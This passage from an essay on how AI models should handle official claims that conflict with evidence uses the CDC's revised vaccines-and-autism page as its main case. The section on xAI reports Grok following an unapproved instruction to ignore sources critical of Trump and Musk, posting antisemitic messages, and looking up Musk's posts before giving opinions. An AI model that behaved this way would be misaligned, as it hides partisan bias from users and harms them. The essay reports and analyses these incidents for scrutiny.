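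If these critics are right, a model that relies on established ratings will adopt their political lean as if it were a measure of credibility. Republicans already have little trust in many of the outlets concerned. Ad Fontes Media (2025), itself a ratings firm, cites Pew's finding that 49% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans trust *The New York Times*. Even *The Wall Street Journal* has the trust of a larger share of Democrats (37%) than Republicans (21%).

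A profession's politics don't show that its findings are wrong. Reinero and colleagues, whose team included researchers who disagreed about the answer, tested this in 2020 using 194 psychology articles whose studies others had tried to repeat. People from across the political spectrum judged whether each article's findings leaned liberal or conservative, and the direction of the lean did not predict whether the results held up. This is good evidence against discounting published research in general because of a field's politics, although it doesn't cover studies that nobody ran because the answer might have been unwelcome.

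News ratings have passed a similar check. Pennycook and Rand reported in 2019 that ratings from ordinary Democrats and Republicans, averaged with equal weight, closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Mosleh and colleagues (2024) found that among 9,000 politically active Twitter users, conservatives shared more links to low-quality sites than liberals did, even when only Republicans rated the sites. A fair rating can therefore give one side a lower average score.

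These checks work best at the extremes. Members of both parties can recognise a site that invents stories, but their agreement about such sites doesn't show that *The New York Times* deserves a higher score than *The Wall Street Journal*. The critics' evidence justifies looking more closely at politically charged findings and at small differences between respectable outlets. It gives little reason to doubt the Danish studies of vaccines and autism, whose authors work outside American party politics and used data from national health records.

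### xAI's instructions to Grok

In February 2025, users found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had standing instructions to ignore all sources saying that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The line excluded sources for their conclusion about two political allies, so it closely fits the definition of partisan discounting.

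xAI began publishing Grok's instructions that May. In early July it added the sentence, "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." The same passage told Grok to look for sources representing all parties, and said there was no need to repeat the assumption to the user.

This instruction is easier to defend because it covered viewpoints rather than facts and applied to left-wing and right-wing media alike. But it didn't require Grok to consider an outlet's record, and it didn't apply to politicians, government agencies or posts on X, the social network Musk also owns. Users who didn't read the published instructions couldn't know that Grok was discounting the media's viewpoints.

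Within days, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. The sentence about the media was probably not the cause. xAI had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and it deleted that line on 8 July. It later blamed a separate change, active for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The sentence about the media stayed in the published instructions for Grok 4, which xAI released the same week.

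Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about contested subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then instructed it to rely on independent analysis instead. There is no evidence that the instruction about the media caused this behavior. But a model that discounts one group of sources has to rely more on others, and its developer needs to check which ones.

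### Tests for partisan discounting

The most direct test is to swap the party or country while keeping the evidence the same, as Loi did, and as Germani and Spitale did. This works well when the label shouldn't matter, but real institutions have different records, so sometimes it should. Suppose that one agency's statements on a subject have been right 95% of the time, and another's only 80% of the time because that agency's leaders often overrule the staff. With no other evidence, a model should be 95% sure of a statement from the first agency and 80% sure of the same statement from the second. That model would fail a strict swap test, while a model that was 88% sure in both cases would pass despite being too unsure of the first agency's statement and too sure of the second's.

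A better version varies the party and the process separately. A developer could describe an invented agency under a Democratic or a Republican president, and say either that its scientists reviewed a page or that political appointees wrote it without them. The process should greatly affect how much the model trusts the page, and the party should have almost no effect. But a model may treat an invented agency fairly and still treat CDC unfairly, because it has read a great deal about CDC. Naming CDC in the test would bring in the agency's real history, in which the developer can't swap the parties.

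Some swaps are also hard to believe. If a prompt attributes a hawkish argument to an anti-war group, a model may reasonably suspect the attribution is false. Loi recommends asking separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and how likely it is that the source really made the argument. Doubt about the attribution shouldn't lower the argument's score.

Another test is to hide the source. A press release from idw, a German science news service, on Germani and Spitale's study advises users to ask a question with and without the source and see whether the answer changes. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models explain politics, replaces party names with labels such as "Party A". It does this with both standard and vague evidence, to see whether a model fills the gaps with prior assumptions about a party. Researchers have also tested people this way. In an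 experiment described in News Co/Lab's *How media brands affect people’s trust in news* (2018), readers trusted articles less when they could see which outlet had published them.

Hiding a name doesn't always hide the source, because a party's policies or style can give it away. Hiding the name can also remove useful evidence. A reader can judge the Danish vaccine studies from their methods and data without knowing who wrote them, but a bare statement that a state has had 40 measles cases is weak evidence unless the reader knows who counted them. A model should therefore trust that number more when it comes from the agency that collects the reports. A model that ignored who made each claim would pass this test perfectly, but it would believe an anonymous post as readily as a health department.

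The last test is whether a model's reason for discounting a source would apply equally to an ally. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists double standards that could fail this test, such as calling one side's expert a "respected analyst" and the other's a "partisan blogger", or attacking a source's motives instead of its information. To apply the test, a developer can ask a model why it discounts a source and then give it a matching case from the other party. If the model discounts the CDC's autism page because political leaders overruled or bypassed the agency's experts, it should also give less weight to the Obama administration's 2011 claim that the data on Plan B were inadequate.

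A reason for discounting a source can sound neutral and still be partisan. The rule "Discount any agency whose head has campaigned against vaccines" names no party, but someone could choose it because it affects only one administration. A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced its answer, so the developer should check it against the results of a swap test.

A fair rule may still produce more warnings about one party if that party's leaders overrule their experts more often. Requiring equal numbers of warnings for each side would then force a model to ignore real interference or report interference that didn't happen. It's better to have reviewers from both parties check a sample of the pages with warnings, and a sample of those without, against the rule.

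## What developers tell models to do, and what an answer should say

A rule about sources can treat both political parties alike without settling what a model should tell a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave. Neither company fully controls what its models do, so these documents are better evidence of what the developers want than of what the models will tell that parent.

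### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's model, Claude, should be "calibrated", meaning as confident in a claim as the evidence justifies, even when this puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies".

Agencies' statements are evidence, and the clause doesn't tell Claude to ignore them. But dozens of studies have examined vaccines and autism, so a new paragraph on the CDC's website should hardly change Claude's confidence. The clause would also let Claude disagree with a medical society, or with the CDC under an earlier president.

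The constitution also says Claude should not create false impressions through "technically true statements", selective emphasis or misleading implication. CDC's sentence that studies have not ruled out a link is technically true, but Claude would break this rule if it repeated the sentence and left out what the studies found. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a failure of honesty. Telling the parent only that opinions differ would be an example.

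Askell and colleagues explain that Claude can describe what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context makes the assumption clear. By the same reasoning, when a user asks for CDC's position on autism, Claude can report what the agency now claims without agreeing with it. Askell and colleagues ask for more care where an answer could cause harm, as with alternative medicine, so Claude should probably add a sentence on the evidence in its answer about autism.

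Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, though it accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. A rule to believe government websites would have been easy to check, but it would have failed when the CDC rewrote its page. But if Claude relies on judgement, outsiders can't predict which official claims it will reject, and it could misread the studies and contradict an agency that is right.

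### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

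A model that followed these values could not present the link as an open question if it knew that the studies strongly suggested there was none. It would also have a reason to mention CDC's page, since a parent might come across it and need to understand why it differs from the model's answer. The two companies' documents therefore lead to nearly the same answer, Anthropic's through its clause on official bodies and OpenAI's through honesty and human agency.

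Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new Spec's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The warning is about people's wishes and choices, so it would apply to a model that hid CDC's page to push the parent towards vaccination, but not to one that contradicted CDC by describing the evidence and left the decision to the parent. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A case where an agency has rewritten its page would be a more useful example.

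A reasonable instruction in an older version of OpenAI's rulebook could have led a model to treat the CDC's claim and the studies as equals. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the instruction, which called for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". A federal health agency is an obvious candidate for a reliable source. The same passage also called for factual accuracy, which would count against treating the two as equals.

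The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks models to provide medical information without giving the definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. This limit suits a parent's question about whether a feverish child should have an injection today. But whether vaccines cause autism is a general question, which a model can answer without diagnosing anyone.

Both companies also limit what their customers can make a model do. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business or agency that builds a chatbot on Claude can have it decline certain questions, but can't have it give false information that could deceive users or endanger their health. A health department could have Claude decline questions about vaccines, but couldn't make it tell parents that vaccines cause autism.

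In an example from OpenAI's 2025 version, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. A chatbot restricted to official pages could tell the parent that it can't consult outside studies. But OpenAI made an exception for instructions marked as confidential, which users would have trouble noticing.

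### US rules for government purchases

The US government sets two conditions of its own for the models it buys, under an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains to agencies how to apply them. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing.

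Under the first condition, "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under the other, "ideological neutrality", models must not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

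Few people would object to most of this wording, and there would be a good case that a model that followed the studies on autism met the first condition. The order is less even-handed about what counts as ideology. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example. An official guided by the order's examples would look harder for bias on the left than on the right.

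Agencies must include the two conditions in new contracts for language models, except those for national security systems. A seller must supply at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. An agency can ask for more, such as the model's instructions for responding when reliable information is contradictory. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that companies could lose federal business this way. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

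The agency that buys a model decides whether it meets the conditions, which is awkward when the agency is also the source of a disputed claim. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on applying the guidance to its own purchases. Suppose an employee there asks a purchased model whether the department's 2025 climate report reflects mainstream science, and the model says it doesn't, citing the National Academies. If the employee reports the answer as biased, the department has to judge the complaint even though its secretary picked the report's authors.

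The department could argue that its report makes the available information "contradictory", so the model should have expressed more uncertainty. The seller could reply that the order also prioritizes scientific inquiry. Vought's guidance names no outside body to settle such a dispute. A seller that lost its contract could appeal to a court or a contract appeals board, but one that hoped for more government work might prefer to change the model.

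Events so far are partly reassuring. On its first day, America.gov, which runs on commercial models, gave answers that contradicted the president, although it later refused to answer some similar questions. A seller can also add special instructions for one agency without changing the model everyone else uses.

Agencies could reduce the conflict of interest by agreeing on factual test questions when they sign the contract, with answers written by an outside scientific body. This wouldn't cover new claims, but it would stop an agency from changing the expected answer after its leaders change a web page.

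### Whether a company may contradict a public body

Some people would object to a private company's model contradicting an agency at all, however good the evidence. Their argument might run as follows:

1. Elected leaders and the people they appoint have authority to speak for the public, and voters and courts can correct them.
2. Nobody elected the AI companies, and their models answer so many people that one company's mistake or bias can spread very widely.
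3. A company usually knows less about a subject than the agency responsible for it.
4. A company that contradicts agencies when it thinks they are wrong has no obvious place to stop, and may have commercial reasons to go on.
5. A model should therefore report the official position and leave it to the public to dispute.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for not training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This passage is about morality and instructions, but someone could have the same worry about facts.

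The first premise is right about decisions, since an election can give a health secretary the power to change the vaccine schedule. But the election has no effect on what a vaccine does to a child. The second premise is the most persuasive of the four. Anthropic shares the concern and asks Claude to be careful about promoting its own views because it talks to so many people. But a model that repeated a false official claim would spread the error just as widely.

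The third premise is a good reason to follow agencies by default. In the autism case, though, the company would be siding with CDC's own scientists, whose earlier conclusion agrees with the published studies. The fourth premise describes a real risk, but requiring a model to cite evidence that anyone can check would help, because a company with only a commercial motive would often have none.

The opposing argument starts from what happens to the parent:

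1. If a model tells a parent that vaccines may cause autism, the parent has a reason to believe it.
2. Large studies make any sizeable effect very unlikely.
3. Presenting a claim as true despite strong evidence against it misleads people, whoever made the claim first.
4. A parent who believes this claim may leave a child unprotected against measles.
5. A model should therefore not assert the claim, even on an agency's authority.

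The argument depends on its second premise, which would be false for many other disputes. A model can be confident and mistaken, so its disagreement with an agency isn't enough, and the argument applies only when the evidence is strong. The argument also needs an extra step to cover CDC's wording, which no evidence can refute. The objection to that wording is that a parent will hear a warning in it, and the evidence counts strongly against that warning.

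The first conclusion requires a model to report the agency's claim, and the second forbids it to present the claim as true. A model can satisfy both by saying, "CDC has disputed this since November 2025, but large studies have found no link." This answer also takes no power away from CDC, since a chatbot can't change a recommendation or an insurance rule.

A stricter version of the first argument would rule out this sentence, on the grounds that a model takes sides as soon as it tells people which position has better support, so it should only describe both. The parent would then have to weigh a government page against Danish health records without help, which defeats much of the purpose of asking. A stricter version of the second argument would leave out the CDC's claim to avoid spreading it. But a parent who found the page later would have no explanation for it, and might reasonably wonder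 why the chatbot hadn't mentioned it.

Reporting both sides also isn't enough when an AI agent has to act. If a parent asks an agent to book "all the recommended vaccines", it must use either the CDC's schedule or the American Academy of Pediatrics', and the two differ on COVID-19. The agent should ask the parent which to follow before booking anything.

### False balance

An answer creates false balance if it presents two positions as roughly equal when the evidence strongly favours one. Even if every sentence is accurate, the answer is misleading because people take equal treatment as a sign that experts are evenly divided.

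In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested how news articles about vaccines and autism affect readers' beliefs. People who read an article that presented both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism than people who read one reporting only the evidence against a link. They were also more likely to think that medical experts disagreed.

Chatbots have made the same mistake. An audit published in *BMJ Open* in 2026 examined answers five chatbots gave to health questions in February 2025. The reviewers looked for inaccuracy and false balance, and judged about half of the answers problematic. The answers about vaccines were among the better ones. The result is a poor guide to how often current chatbots fail, because the researchers chose questions likely to draw out misinformation and the models are now almost two years old.

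An authoritative label can sway the model as well as the reader, so a model could give the CDC's page too much weight before it starts writing. Developers could ask it to assess the studies first and add the names of official bodies afterwards.

Attempts to remove political bias can also produce false balance if developers measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Checking that each side gets a fair hearing makes sense for a question such as whether the government should pay for child care. But if a developer applied the same check to whether vaccines cause autism, because the two parties' leaders disagree about it, a model would score better by understating the evidence that they don't.

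A model can also sound too certain. It would be wrong to tell the parent that studies have tested every infant vaccine as thoroughly as MMR. A parent who later learned of the Institute of Medicine's inconclusive 2012 finding on the whooping cough vaccine might doubt the rest of the answer, including the part about MMR, where the evidence is much stronger.

### An answer about vaccines and autism

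A good answer to the parent's question could read:

> No, the evidence does not show that vaccines cause autism. The evidence against a link is strongest for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found that autism was no more common among those who had received it, and large studies in other countries found the same. Researchers have studied each of the other infant vaccines less, but they have tested ingredients such as thimerosal and aluminium and found no link. You may come across a CDC page that seems to contradict this. Since 19 November 2025, CDC has used that page to dispute the statement that vaccines don't cause autism, arguing that researchers haven't ruled out a link. No study could rule out every possible link, however small. The health secretary has said he ordered the change, and CDC officials told reporters that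 the agency's own experts had no part in it. In June 2026, CDC's page for parents still gave the answer "No" to this question. This conclusion would change if large, careful studies in several countries found more autism among vaccinated children, and differences between the families could not explain it.

The finding comes first because many people read only the first sentence. The date of CDC's change matters because the agency could edit the page again, and the parent may have seen an older copy. A model with web access should check the current text before giving this answer.

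The answer identifies who ordered the change but doesn't mention a party, so the same wording would be fair if a Democratic secretary had ordered it. It attributes the claim that the experts were excluded to CDC officials because only unnamed sources support it.

The last paragraph gives the parent a way to judge future news. One small study with a surprising result wouldn't meet the standard, and neither would another edit to the page. The paragraph also shows that the conclusion could turn out to be wrong, which a sceptical parent may find more convincing than a flat assurance.

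A voice assistant would need a much shorter answer, such as "No, large studies have found no link, although a CDC page has disputed that since November 2025." This leaves out the reason for the dispute, which the assistant can offer to explain.

What the model knows about the user may change how it explains a finding but shouldn't change the finding. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new Spec has a subsection on using earlier conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. If a parent has said they distrust the CDC, the model could spend more time on the Danish data and less on the agency. It shouldn't express more or less confidence in its answer about autism because the parent votes Republican.

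### An answer when the evidence is unsettled

Suppose the parent then asks whether a healthy 18-month-old should have a COVID-19 vaccine. A good answer would look quite different:

> It's a close call, and medical bodies disagree. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends the vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months, because COVID-19 is more often serious at that age than in older children. Under the CDC schedule in effect in August 2026, parents of healthy children decide with their doctor. Britain's vaccine advisers do not routinely recommend it for healthy toddlers. Most healthy toddlers recover without hospital treatment, so the vaccine can prevent serious illness in only a small number of them. It is less clear how much it helps a child who has already had the virus. Some parents will want even a small reduction in risk, while others will feel it doesn't justify another injection.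 A large, recent study comparing hospital admissions among vaccinated and unvaccinated toddlers would make the choice easier. The case for vaccination is much stronger if your child was born very early or has a lung condition or a weakened immune system, so it would help to mention this to your doctor.

Here the model gives the three bodies similar space and doesn't choose between them. This balance is justified because the benefit to a healthy toddler is small and uncertain, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is worth an injection. The model should still be firm about what is clear, such as the greater danger to children with weakened immune systems.

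Official bodies disagree in both cases, so a model can't decide which kind of answer to give from disagreement alone and has to consider why they disagree. Otherwise, any government could make a settled question look open by publishing a page. On the COVID-19 vaccine, official bodies draw different conclusions from uncertain evidence about a small benefit. On autism, CDC's leaders changed the agency's position without new studies showing a link between vaccines and autism.
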